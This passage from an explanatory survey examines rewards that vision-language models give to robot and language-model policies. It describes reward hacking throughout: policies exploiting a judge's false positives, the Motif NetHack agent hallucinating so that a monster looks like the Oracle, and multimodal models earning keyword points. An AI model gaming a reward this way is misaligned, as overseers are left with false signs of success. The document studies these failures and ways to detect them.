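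Measuring force requires a sensor, and the policy would need the sensor's reading too. The 39 numbers that the policy receives in Meta-World include no force reading, so a force penalty would lower its reward for something it could only infer from positions. Force isn't visible in the VLM's images either, so the designer has to write the penalty by hand or print the reading on the image, much as VARP draws the gripper's path. Both options require the laboratory to fit sensors for each task, which learning from images was meant to avoid.

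Lang and colleagues suggest changing the learning algorithm instead, so that it accounts for what the evaluator can't see. They tried this in four settings of their toy tasks. The ordinary method learned a wrong policy in all four, while a method given the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had switched off the error messages, so no number of comparisons could reveal how much the evaluator minded the agent switching them off.

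This remedy also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, which is difficult with people. It may be easier with a VLM, because researchers can query it thousands of times about simulated scenes whose true state they know. They could measure how often it mistakes a hand covering an object for a hand grasping it, and correct for that error. Lang and colleagues also mention combining a few expensive labels based on full information with many cheap ones.

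Hand-written rewards have gaps too. The formulas Chen and colleagues print for Sweep Into and Drawer Open have no term for force, speed or damage, so replacing them with the learned reward removes no safeguard on these tasks. The two kinds of reward tend to miss different things. A formula can include any quantity the simulator measures, such as torque, and anyone who reads it can check whether a term is there. A picture shows the fallen cup even if nobody thought to write a term for cups. Using pictures for what is visible and measured penalties for what isn't would cover more than either does alone.

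Benchmark results are unlikely to reveal these gaps. The success bonus in Sweep Into depends only on whether the cube is within a set radius of the hole, so a policy that slams the cube in earns the same bonus as one that slides it in gently. Wang and colleagues advise examining a learned policy's behaviour before using it where safety matters. This will require a different viewpoint from the training camera's and a way to measure force.

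## How do policies exploit errors in the reward?

A policy can exploit errors even in a reward learned from correct labels, and a VLM's judgements are often wrong. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) trained a simulated arm on Assemble-Nut, a Meta-World task where it has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The only reward came from Qwen3-VL, which was given the video so far after every step and output 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 otherwise. In five runs, the reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task.

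In this example the VLM checked for success instead of comparing two pictures. The other experiments in this section use similarity scores, fixed rules or comparisons of text. They show how policies exploit a faulty reward, but they don't measure how often this happens with a VLM's preference labels.

### What the success test got wrong

Gumbsch and colleagues took three successful demonstrations of each task, cut each one off after every step, and had the VLM judge the clips. The correct answer is 0 for a clip that stops before the task is complete and 1 for any later one. They then improved the instruction with a method called Demo2Reward. A second VLM receives the current instruction, its error rates, a demonstration with the correct answers and a few misjudged clips, and proposes new wording. The method keeps the new wording if it scores better on the clips, and repeats the process 100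 times.

| Task | Unfinished clips called successes, before → after | Finished clips recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

On the can task, the VLM often answered 1 while the arm was still picking up the can. On Assemble-Nut, it gave fewer false positives but missed nearly every success, so an unfinished clip was about nine times as likely to earn the reward as a finished one. If the VLM judged the arm's own attempts the same way, putting the nut on the peg would usually have reduced the arm's reward. Gumbsch and colleagues attribute the failure to the false positives, but the missed successes probably contributed.

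The score that decides between two wordings is

score = share of unfinished clips judged correctly + 0.01 × share of finished clips judged correctly

For the can, the original instruction scores 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749, and the final one scores 1 + 0.007 = 1.007. One extra percentage point of false positives lowers the score as much as missing every success. An instruction that makes the VLM always answer 0 therefore scores 1, which is far better than the original. The search rarely recovered once it had found such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it ten times for each task and kept the best result.

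### How many rewards go to real successes

A false-positive rate of 26.1% does most damage when the policy rarely succeeds, because there are so many failures to misjudge. If 2% of 1,000 attempts succeed, the VLM rewards all 20 successes and also 26.1% of the 980 failures, which is about 256. Only 20 of 276 rewards, or 7%, then go to real successes. The share rises as the policy improves:

| True success rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are real |
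|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 256 | 7% |
| 20% | 200 | 209 | 49% |
| 50% | 500 | 131 | 79% |

With the final instruction and a 2% success rate, the VLM would reward about 14 successes and no failures. At that success rate, even a VLM that recognises every success needs a false-positive rate below about 2% for most of its rewards to go to actual successes.

These figures assume that the VLM misjudges the policy's failures as often as it misjudged unfinished demonstrations. The error rate may be lower for a policy early in training that never touches the can, and much higher for one that has learned what the VLM rewards.

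The overall rate also doesn't determine what the policy learns, because a policy can exploit errors only if they depend on what it does. If every failure had the same 26.1% chance of a reward, a success would still earn almost four times as much on average, so learning would be slow and noisy but would favour putting the can in the container. If the VLM instead outputs 1 whenever the gripper lifts the can, lifting earns as much as finishing the task and is easier to learn.

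### Why training finds the errors

Policy training repeats whatever has earned a high reward. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus a random error. Among many attempts, the ones with the highest learned rewards will include some that are really good and some that the reward model merely overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed:

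expected true gain = (learned reward − its average) × V(true) / [V(true) + V(error)]

V is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Errors like these exaggerate progress, but they never cause a higher learned reward to go with a worse result.

Gao and colleagues trained a language model, the policy, to answer written prompts. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they trained the policy to score highly on one of the smaller models, its score from that model kept rising, but its score from the large model rose at first and then fell. They call this over-optimisation, and they think it happens mostly because the policy starts to give answers unlike any in the smaller model's training data.

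They describe the large model's score as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's outputs differ from those of the starting policy:

score = d × (α − β ln d)

The two constants depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. It falls back to zero, the starting policy's score, when d is 7.4, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

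More labels and larger reward models gave higher peaks and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. This threshold doesn't carry over to robots, since CoRe's reward model learned something useful from 500 labels on a single narrow task. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fits a law that includes the amounts of both preference data and optimisation. The law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments, which also use language models.

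Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. This doesn't fit Krakovna and colleagues' argument that stronger learners find more loopholes, but a comparison of two model sizes is not enough to refute it.

The labels in this experiment were correct by definition, so the decline came entirely from how the smaller reward models generalised. If a VLM supplied the labels, its mistakes would add to these generalisation errors.

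High accuracy on stored pictures gives little protection against exploitation, because it doesn't limit the error in other states. Suppose instead that the learned reward is within ε of the true reward in every state, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ. The learned return of any policy is then off by at most ε / (1 − γ), so the policy with the highest learned return falls short of the best policy by at most twice that amount. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 2, out of a maximum return of 100.

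A small average error gives no such guarantee. Suppose one stored picture in 1,000 shows the gripper in front of the drawer handle. The reward model gives that picture 1 instead of 0 and makes no other mistakes, so its average error is 0.001. A policy that keeps the gripper there forever has a learned return of 100 and a true return of 0. If the reward model were tested on more pictures from the same store, it would again score 99.9% of them correctly, because the pictures come from earlier policies that rarely put the gripper there. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where strong optimisation leads to outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality then largely determine the score.

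### Rewards for falling off a cliff

A reward function can err by rewarding failures or by not rewarding successes. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that rewarding failures does more harm. They trained agents in three games: the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge; Minigrid, a grid world with instructions to follow; and Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. All three rarely give rewards. The researchers added a second reward for how closely the agent's play matched the current line of a written walkthrough, as measured by a CLIP-type model they had fine-tuned on expert play.

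These are the scores for one of the two similarity rewards they tried. Higher is better, and the scales differ between games:

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Similarity to the walkthrough | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, with the researchers' fix | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Novelty (a reward for unfamiliar observations) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
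| Novelty and similarity, with the fix | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, agents did worse with the plain similarity reward than with no added reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, it rewarded agents even for falling off cliffs. The similarity also stayed high when the researchers played a clip backwards or put "do not" in front of the instruction.

To compare false negatives with false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with a perfect reward for each step of the walkthrough and then introduced errors. One version left out x% of the rewards. The other kept them all and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The false positives did more damage, but the two versions didn't contain equal amounts of error. If a game has 10 steps worth 1 each and 1,000 places on the map, then at x = 10 the first version removes one reward of 1, while the second adds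 100 false rewards totalling 10. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can do more harm than a few missing ones, but not that false positives are worse in general.

Missing rewards are harmless only if the policy still receives enough correct ones. With the original Assemble-Nut instruction, the VLM recognised 0.6% of finished clips, which would leave a policy almost nothing to learn from even without false positives.

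A fix called BiMI rewards the agent only when the similarity passes a strict threshold, and only once per instruction. It also subtracts the share of recent steps on which that instruction passed the threshold, so if "climb the ladder" has passed on 60% of recent steps, a new match earns 0.4 instead of 1. BiMI tripled the Minigrid score, but the similarity reward still did worse than novelty alone in every game. Combined with novelty, it clearly beat novelty alone only in Montezuma's Revenge, and it did much worse in Crafter.

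### An agent that hallucinated its goal

NetHack is a dungeon game in which short text messages describe what happens. *Motif* (2023) applied a method closely resembling RL-VLM-F to the game, but with text instead of pictures. The language model Llama 2 compared pairs of messages, and a reward model learned from its preferences. One task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The environment gave the agent a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle, and the researchers added the learned reward to this.

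The agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts, on a task where no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. When the researchers watched it play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a hallucinogenic monster, then killed and ate it. While the agent hallucinated, other monsters kept changing their appearance, so it stood next to one without attacking until it looked like the Oracle. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) later noted, the environment's reward function did not account for the hallucination. It checked only how the neighbouring character looked, so the environment counted the task as complete.

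The agent exploited the hand-written success test here, not the reward learned from Llama 2's preferences. But an agent trained on the success test alone never found the exploit. The learned reward encouraged the first agent to survive and fight, and those skills let it find the exploit.

This matters for methods that combine a VLM's preferences with a success signal. VLM-PBRS guarantees that the reward it adds won't change which policy is best under the true reward. If the success test has a loophole, the best policy under that test may be one that exploits it, and a helpful added reward can make training reach that policy sooner.

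When the researchers reworded Llama 2's prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. This result is encouraging, but rewording is a poor defence because nobody could have known beforehand which wording would lead to which behaviour. Closing the loophole by counting success only when the agent was not hallucinating is more dependable. Under that test, the agent still learned the task, though it succeeded less often.

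Motif also guards against agents collecting the same reward repeatedly, as in the loop that VLM-AR3L's formulas would allow. It divides the reward for a message by a power of the number of times that message has already appeared in the episode, so each repetition earns less.

### When the policy is itself a vision-language model

Training a VLM to answer questions makes it possible to measure reward hacking on thousands of outputs. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes on pictures paired with questions. The model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The researchers compared three automatic rewards:

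- The outcome-only reward looks at the form of the answer and strongly favours refusals.
- The answer-aware reward also checks for keywords from a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward adds points for mentioning things in the picture, again checked by keywords, and a penalty for invented details.

A much larger VLM then judged each answer. These are the shares that it classified as reward hacking:

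| Size of the trained model | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, and the answer-aware reward reduced hacking at every size. Training on the outcome-only reward still made 54.9% of the largest model's answers worse. Its answers improved on average with the answer-aware reward, but 26.4% got worse. Questions on the border between harmless and risky raised the hacking rates, from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model with the outcome-only reward.

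In several settings, reward hacking was more common among answers whose reward rose during training than among all answers. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that training created new failures rather than only preserving old ones.

The evidence-aware reward contained more information than the answer-aware one but had a higher hacking rate at every size. A model can earn keyword points by naming objects without using the picture to answer. A robot could exploit a similar bonus, for example by closing its gripper near an object if the reward gives points for a closed gripper.

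Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps when the check is reliable. With a VLM as the checker, adding visual evidence lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. But this result comes from questions about charts, so the task changed along with the checker. The same VLM was also both the checker in training and the judge afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from answers that suited that judge.

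The learning algorithm also affected how often policies hacked the reward. In a stress test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. Hacking rates stayed between 48% and 53% with the GRPO algorithm and between 67% and 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards and so learns the shortcut more slowly. If so, GRPO could help limit reward hacking, but it may also slow learning from a good reward.

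### Fresh labels and several reward models

RL-VLM-F and SPEAR keep collecting labels as the policy changes, which should correct a reward model that has generalised badly. Once a policy starts to exploit an error, pictures of the exploit accumulate in the image store. If they make up a tenth of the store, 18% of random pairs contain exactly one such picture. Each correct label on one of these pairs lowers the exploit's reward unless the other picture is just as bad.

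Christiano and colleagues' trouble with collecting labels only at the start supports this reasoning. Gao and colleagues calculated how much repeated labelling might help. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true score rises by

β × d × ln k

In the example above, the score fell back to zero at d = 7.4. Four stages would raise it to 5.1, well above the single-stage peak of 1.36. The 5.1 is calculated rather than measured, assuming that α and β are the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short.

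New labels from the same labeller can't correct its systematic errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a reward based on an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots.

Training several reward models has the same limit. Networks that start from different weights tend to score unfamiliar pictures differently. If three of them give a strange picture 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4, but a cautious method can use the lowest value, 0.1. Cautious methods like this can reduce over-optimisation in language models, even when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Yao and colleagues cite work on image generation in which ensembles only partly solved the problem. All three networks in RL-VLM-F learn from the same VLM's labels, so a systematic labelling error could lead all three to give 0.9 to a can that the arm has only lifted, and using the lowest value would not help.

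### Stricter prompts

Demo2Reward provides the most direct evidence for VLM rewards, because Gumbsch and colleagues measured both how accurate the judgements were and what the policies learned. The VLM judged each episode once, at the end. The learning algorithm started from a policy that imitated demonstrations and, at each step, chose between that policy's action and a newly learned one.

On four Meta-World tasks, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the original ones, averaged over ten runs. The hand-written success test led to peak success rates of only 60% to 80%, and Demo2Reward came close to it on one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine. Demo2Reward also did better than the original instructions on both tasks in another simulator, including the can task.

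On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward matched a hand-defined success test and, after about 100 episodes, had a 20% higher success rate than the original instruction. The experiment had only three runs, and the success test checked the gripper's position, not the lid's.

The new instruction is safer, but it makes the VLM miss successes. For the square nut, the VLM recognised only 6.7% of the clips that showed the finished task. At that rate, if 20 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, it would reward only one or two of them. A policy that starts with imitation can succeed often enough to learn even when so few successes are rewarded, but one that starts from random movements probably couldn't.

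The clips also show only successes cut short, not real failures, so a prompt with no false positives on three demonstrations may still produce many on behaviour that no demonstration contains. Some of the wordings look fragile. For a task of closing a box with its cover, one instruction tells the VLM to answer 1 if the gripper has lifted the box and a green dot is visible on top. Read literally, this rewards lifting the box. Policies trained with it reached success rates similar to the others, so the VLM evidently didn't apply it that literally to their attempts, but a policy trained for longer might learn to exploit the literal reading.

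A VLM four times as large did no better as a judge, and asking the VLM to explain its answers made the resulting policies worse.

Gumbsch and colleagues leave preference labels to future work. The nearest equivalent is prompting the VLM to abstain when in doubt, as SPEAR does. Abstaining removes doubtful labels but can't remove confident mistakes.

### Keeping the policy close to where it started

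To keep a policy from moving too far from the reward model's data, training can penalise it for moving. Language-model training often does this by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from its initial version. Gao and colleagues found that the true score in their experiments depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. The penalty only limited how far the policy moved, so it worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

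Keeping a policy close to its starting policy is a useful defence only if the starting policy is good. RL-VLM-F begins with random movements, and a policy that has to stay close to those will never open a drawer. The defence suits robots that start from demonstrations or recordings. Venkataraman and colleagues' policy still worked when most of the labels on expert recordings were wrong, because it could only imitate recorded actions. The same restriction would keep it from becoming much better than the recordings.

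Applying a limit early may matter as much as making it strong. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos and checked how often its answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. The share of unchanged answers jumped from about 76% to 91% within roughly a dozen training steps. When Xu penalized correct answers that survived shuffling before the jump, the share fell to 60%. The same penalty, applied for the same number of steps after the jump, left the share between 78% and 88%.

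However, Xu's penalty also creates a faulty reward. A correct answer normally earns 1, including 0.1 for its format, and the penalty deducts 1 if the answer stays the same when the frames are shuffled. The correct answer then earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The model therefore earns more by answering wrongly when a question doesn't depend on the order of the frames. With the penalty on throughout training, accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated the 82%, but the reward for wrong answers could explain part of the fall.

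Stopping early also requires knowing when the true score has peaked. The learned reward keeps rising after that point, so someone has to judge a few attempts independently. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time by a VLM's labels, but a person watches five attempts and sees all five fail, the labels are probably wrong. With a true success rate of 80%, the chance of five failures in a row would be about 1 in 3,000.

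## What does it mean to rely on an AI for feedback?

A person who watches five attempts can catch a bad reward because their judgement is independent of the VLM that gave the labels. In RL-VLM-F, people write only the goal phrase, and the VLM does all the labelling. Developers of language models had begun replacing human labels with AI labels in 2022, and they have compared the two more directly than robotics researchers have.

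### From human labels to AI labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chat assistant that was both helpful and harmless. In their earlier work at the AI company Anthropic, people had compared pairs of answers for both qualities. This time they kept the human labels for helpfulness but had a language model provide all the labels for harmlessness. Given a harmful request, two answers and a written principle, the model chose the answer that better fitted the principle. The researchers then trained one reward model on both sets of labels. Before this stage, they had the assistant criticise and rewrite its own answers, and trained it on the improved versions.

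Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained with human labels for harm. People still defined harmlessness, but with about ten sentences instead of tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues admit they chose those sentences in a fairly ad hoc way, and warn that automating supervision may obscure how decisions are made.

Because *Constitutional AI* mixed two kinds of label and added the rewriting stage, it couldn't show how good AI labels are on their own. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made that comparison at Google. The abbreviations stand for reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback. They trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model, and had people judge the results:

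| Measure | Starting model | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, and people who saw the two policies' summaries side by side preferred each equally often. PaLM 2's labels for summaries agreed with human labels 78% of the time, while human labellers agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison favours PaLM 2 because Lee and colleagues calculated the 78% only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident.

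AI feedback has since spread beyond preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers now also use AI judges to evaluate models, and to score answers against a list of criteria in fields where no program can check the answers.

### The case for AI labels

The usual argument for AI labels is that they are cheaper than human ones. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents at GPT-4's 2023 prices, and a human label 67 cents. But their labellers had to read a post and two summaries, about 300 words, while a clip of a robot takes seconds to watch. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human labels cost $36, or 0.7 cents each, about an eighth of the price of Lee and colleagues' AI label.

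A VLM isn't always faster than a person, either. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 1.5 Pro takes about five seconds per query, which is no faster than Christiano and colleagues' contractors. Because of the fees, Ghosh's team tested Gemini on only some of their tasks. For short robot clips, scale is a better reason than speed to use a VLM, because a team can send many queries at once, at any hour, without recruiting people to make 20,000 comparisons.

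Labelling at scale also makes the objective easier to change. Bai and colleagues used AI feedback partly to avoid collecting new human labels each time they changed it. A robot designer who rewords the goal can likewise have the VLM relabel every stored pair, instead of asking people to label them all again.

Consistency is a less clear advantage of AI feedback. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. Human feedback is certainly noisy, since people disagree on about a quarter of the summary pairs, but the claim that it has low bias is more doubtful. Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave evasive answers, which Bai and colleagues attribute to crowdworkers rewarding evasion whenever a request was harmful. The people who mistook a hovering robot hand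 for a grasping one also shared an error.

Some recent evidence favours combining human and AI labelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on training reward models for language models, people working without language-model tools reached an agreement score of 81%. A language model guided by people scored 87%, or 93% with an added retrieval step. These scores measure the labels, but better labels may not produce a better policy. When Lee and colleagues added AI labels to human ones, the resulting policy did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

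*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out a similar gap in the tests of HyPER, a system that decides which comparisons should go to people and which to a model. Its developers tested the reward models and used them to pick the best of several answers, but didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a proof that combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones can recover human preferences under suitable conditions.

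Robotics has less evidence of this kind. *DAPPER* (2025), which is about teaching robots skills with few queries, includes a preliminary test of replacing human labels with VLM labels. It warns that VLMs are often overconfident in their choices. If a VLM's confidence doesn't indicate when it is likely to be wrong, its doubtful labels have to be identified some other way.

### Sending doubtful pairs to people

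*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefVLM, a method that uses the reward model for this. The automatic labeller is LIV, a contrastive model similar to CLIP but designed for robot control. It scores each frame of a 50-step clip by how well it matches the goal text, adds up the scores, and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred.

PrefVLM then calculates how surprising each label is to the current reward model:

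surprise = −ln P(the clip that LIV chose)

P is the Bradley-Terry probability, so the surprise is the same as the cross-entropy loss for that pair. Two thresholds determine what happens next:

| Surprise | What PrefVLM does with LIV's label |
|---|---|
| Below a lower threshold, which changes during training | Keeps it |
| Between the thresholds | May send the pair to a person, if the budget allows |
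| Above 6.9, so P is below 0.1% | Reverses it |

The human labels train the reward model and adjust two small sets of layers added to LIV. These layers are also trained to predict which action the arm took between two frames. Without this second task, the success rate rose at first and later fell, because the human labels described the behavior of an early, clumsy policy and LIV's labels got worse as the policy improved.

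On five Meta-World tasks, with five runs each, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched the success rates of PEBBLE with 2,000. When LIV had already adapted to a related task, such as closing a door before closing a drawer, 500 labels were enough to match PEBBLE with 2,000. Having people label randomly chosen pairs gave worse results than having them label the doubtful ones, but still better results than PEBBLE with the same number of labels.

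These "human" labels probably did not come from people. Ghosh and colleagues describe no human labellers, and their main comparison, with five tasks and five runs of each method, would have needed about 125,000 labels. For the benchmark tests in *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues used a program that labels clips by reading the true reward. If Ghosh and colleagues also used a program, the saving in labels assumes a labeller who never makes a mistake. Real people would probably make more mistakes on the pairs that PrefVLM sends them than on random pairs, because the two clips in a pair that confuses a model are often about equally good.

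The 2026 paper extends the method to eight tasks and reports savings of 50% to 80%, the largest on opening a drawer. It also tests Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of the person. This matched or beat RL-VLM-F while using 10,000 Gemini queries instead of 20,000, since LIV labels a pair in under a hundredth of a second. Replacing the person with Gemini saves money, but it leaves no one to correct the models.

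### The same mistake in every label

Ghosh and colleagues also tested PrefVLM's filter without any human labels. The policies hardly improved, and they concluded that filtering had amplified LIV's errors. The filter keeps a label when it matches the reward model's prediction, but the reward model was itself trained on LIV's labels. If LIV consistently labels the wrong clip as better, the reward model learns to predict the same choice, so the filter keeps the wrong labels and flags the occasional right one as probably wrong.

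This is direct evidence that one labeller's errors can reinforce themselves, although LIV is a much weaker labeller than Gemini. Having people label some pairs only partly solves the problem. When LIV and the reward model make the same mistake on a pair, the label looks unsurprising, so PrefVLM never sends that pair to a person.

With several human labellers, some errors cancel out. If five people each independently mislabel a pair 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. Querying a model five times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake every time. Lee and colleagues tried something similar to repeated querying by having PaLM 2 write 16 explanations for each pair and averaging the resulting preferences. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. They suspect that the randomness needed to get different explanations also made each one worse, so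 the test doesn't isolate repeated errors, but averaging clearly didn't remove them.

Content in the scene can also sway a VLM's judgement, and a single labeller exposes every label to the same influence.

### When there is nothing to check against

People most need a learned reward when they can neither write a formula for the task nor test for success automatically. For such a task, nobody can calculate how often the labels are right. Nearly all the evidence for the method therefore comes from tasks where it is least needed, such as opening a simulated drawer whose position the benchmark already provides.

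The danger that a failure will go unnoticed has been argued for but not measured, because any experiment that measured the failure would have to include a check that could reveal it. The nearest evidence comes from cases where one measure looked fine and another revealed a problem. In the Demo2Reward study, the VLM's reward rose even though the arm never put the nut on the peg. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on the benchmark's hand-written reward. It earned the maximum score while walking on one leg, which they discovered by watching it. They then used a reward learned from 200 human comparisons to train it to use both legs.

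Testing the reward model on stored human labels can't replace checking what the policy does. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on AI labels from a plain prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The first agreed with 77.9% of the human labels set aside for testing, and the second with 74.2%. Yet people preferred the summaries from the second model's policy 59% of the time, so a team that looked only at the test labels would have picked the worse reward model.

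### An audit of 59 failures

A team without an automatic success test can still have a person check a sample of attempts. Suppose a robot has learned to fold towels from a VLM's labels. The team stops training and records attempts by the current policy. A person who can't see the rewards watches each attempt, ideally from a different angle, and marks it as a success or a failure. Once the person has marked 59 failures, the team checks how many of them the reward counted as successes and finds none.

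If the false-positive rate is p, the chance of finding none in n failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. A false-positive rate of 5% or more would therefore produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. With 58 failures the chance would be 0.051, which is just too high. Lower limits take more work:

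| False-positive rate to rule out | Failures needed, with no false positives |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 2% or more | 149 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

If one of the 59 failures turns out to be a false positive, the team can claim only that the rate is below about 7.8%.

A rate just under 5% would still be too high for a policy that succeeds in only 2% of its attempts, because most of the rewards would go to failures. Such a policy at least produces 59 failures in about 60 attempts, while a policy that succeeds 80% of the time would need about 295, and someone may have to unfold the towel after each attempt.

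A reward learned from comparisons has no fixed value that means success, so the team has one more decision to make. The team could choose a threshold before the audit, or it could match 59 failed attempts with 59 successful ones and count the pairs in which the failed attempt received the higher reward.

The result holds only for the policy that made those attempts. Further training can lead to new kinds of failure. If the next version learns to hold the towel up so that it hides the table, and the reward counts this as folded, the earlier 59 failures won't include any of this kind. The team would have to repeat the audit during training, or at least audit the final policy before using it. Changing the towel or lighting could also invalidate the result.

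### When the provider changes the model

Many of the labels in this field come from models that a company hosts and can change or withdraw. Lee and colleagues warn that others may not be able to reproduce their results exactly, because the PaLM 2 models available through Google's cloud service are "subject to change". They didn't measure the effect of any such change, so the case that it puts a reward at risk rests mostly on argument. In CoRe, deliberately switching to a newer Gemini model raised the policy's success rate, which is indirect evidence that a model change can affect the reward.

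Switching to a better VLM in the middle of training can still cause problems, because the reward model learns from the old and new labels together. Suppose the goal is to move a glass of water to a target without spilling "too many" droplets. The old VLM prefers a glass on the target with 2% spilled to a full glass half a unit away in 90% of comparisons, but the new VLM does so in only 10%. With equal numbers of labels from each, the reward model learns that the two images are equally good, which doesn't match either VLM's preferences.

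A team can keep the labelling model from changing by running an open model on its own computers, as Wu and colleagues did for SPEAR. With a hosted model, it can send the same set of pairs before each round of labelling and count how many answers have changed. Some answers may vary between queries even when the model is the same, so the team needs to measure that variation first.

### A judge related to the policy

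In Wang and colleagues' RL-VLM-F, the policy is a small network unrelated to Gemini. Developers of language models, by contrast, often build the policy and its judge from the same model family. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that this is risky in the long run because the policy and its evaluator are likely to adapt to each other during training and develop the same blind spots.

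A policy can still improve when its judge is closely related to it. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the same model the policy started from. It rated each reply from 1 to 10, and after training, people preferred the policy's replies to the original model's 66% of the time. In another, the labeller was no larger than the policy and agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, but the policy still beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when it was trained with a larger labeller. These results count against a suggestion, reported in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, that much of the gain from AI feedback comes from using a judge far stronger than the policy.

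Neither experiment included an equally good judge from another model family, so they can't show whether the policy kept weaknesses that a related judge missed. This matters for robots when the policy also uses a VLM to interpret the camera image. Suppose the policy and the judge share an image encoder that captures little information about depth. The policy closes its gripper in front of the cup because it can't detect the gap, and the judge approves the attempt for the same reason. To measure the effect, researchers could train the same policy separately with two equally accurate judges, only one of them related to it, and have people count each judge's false positives.
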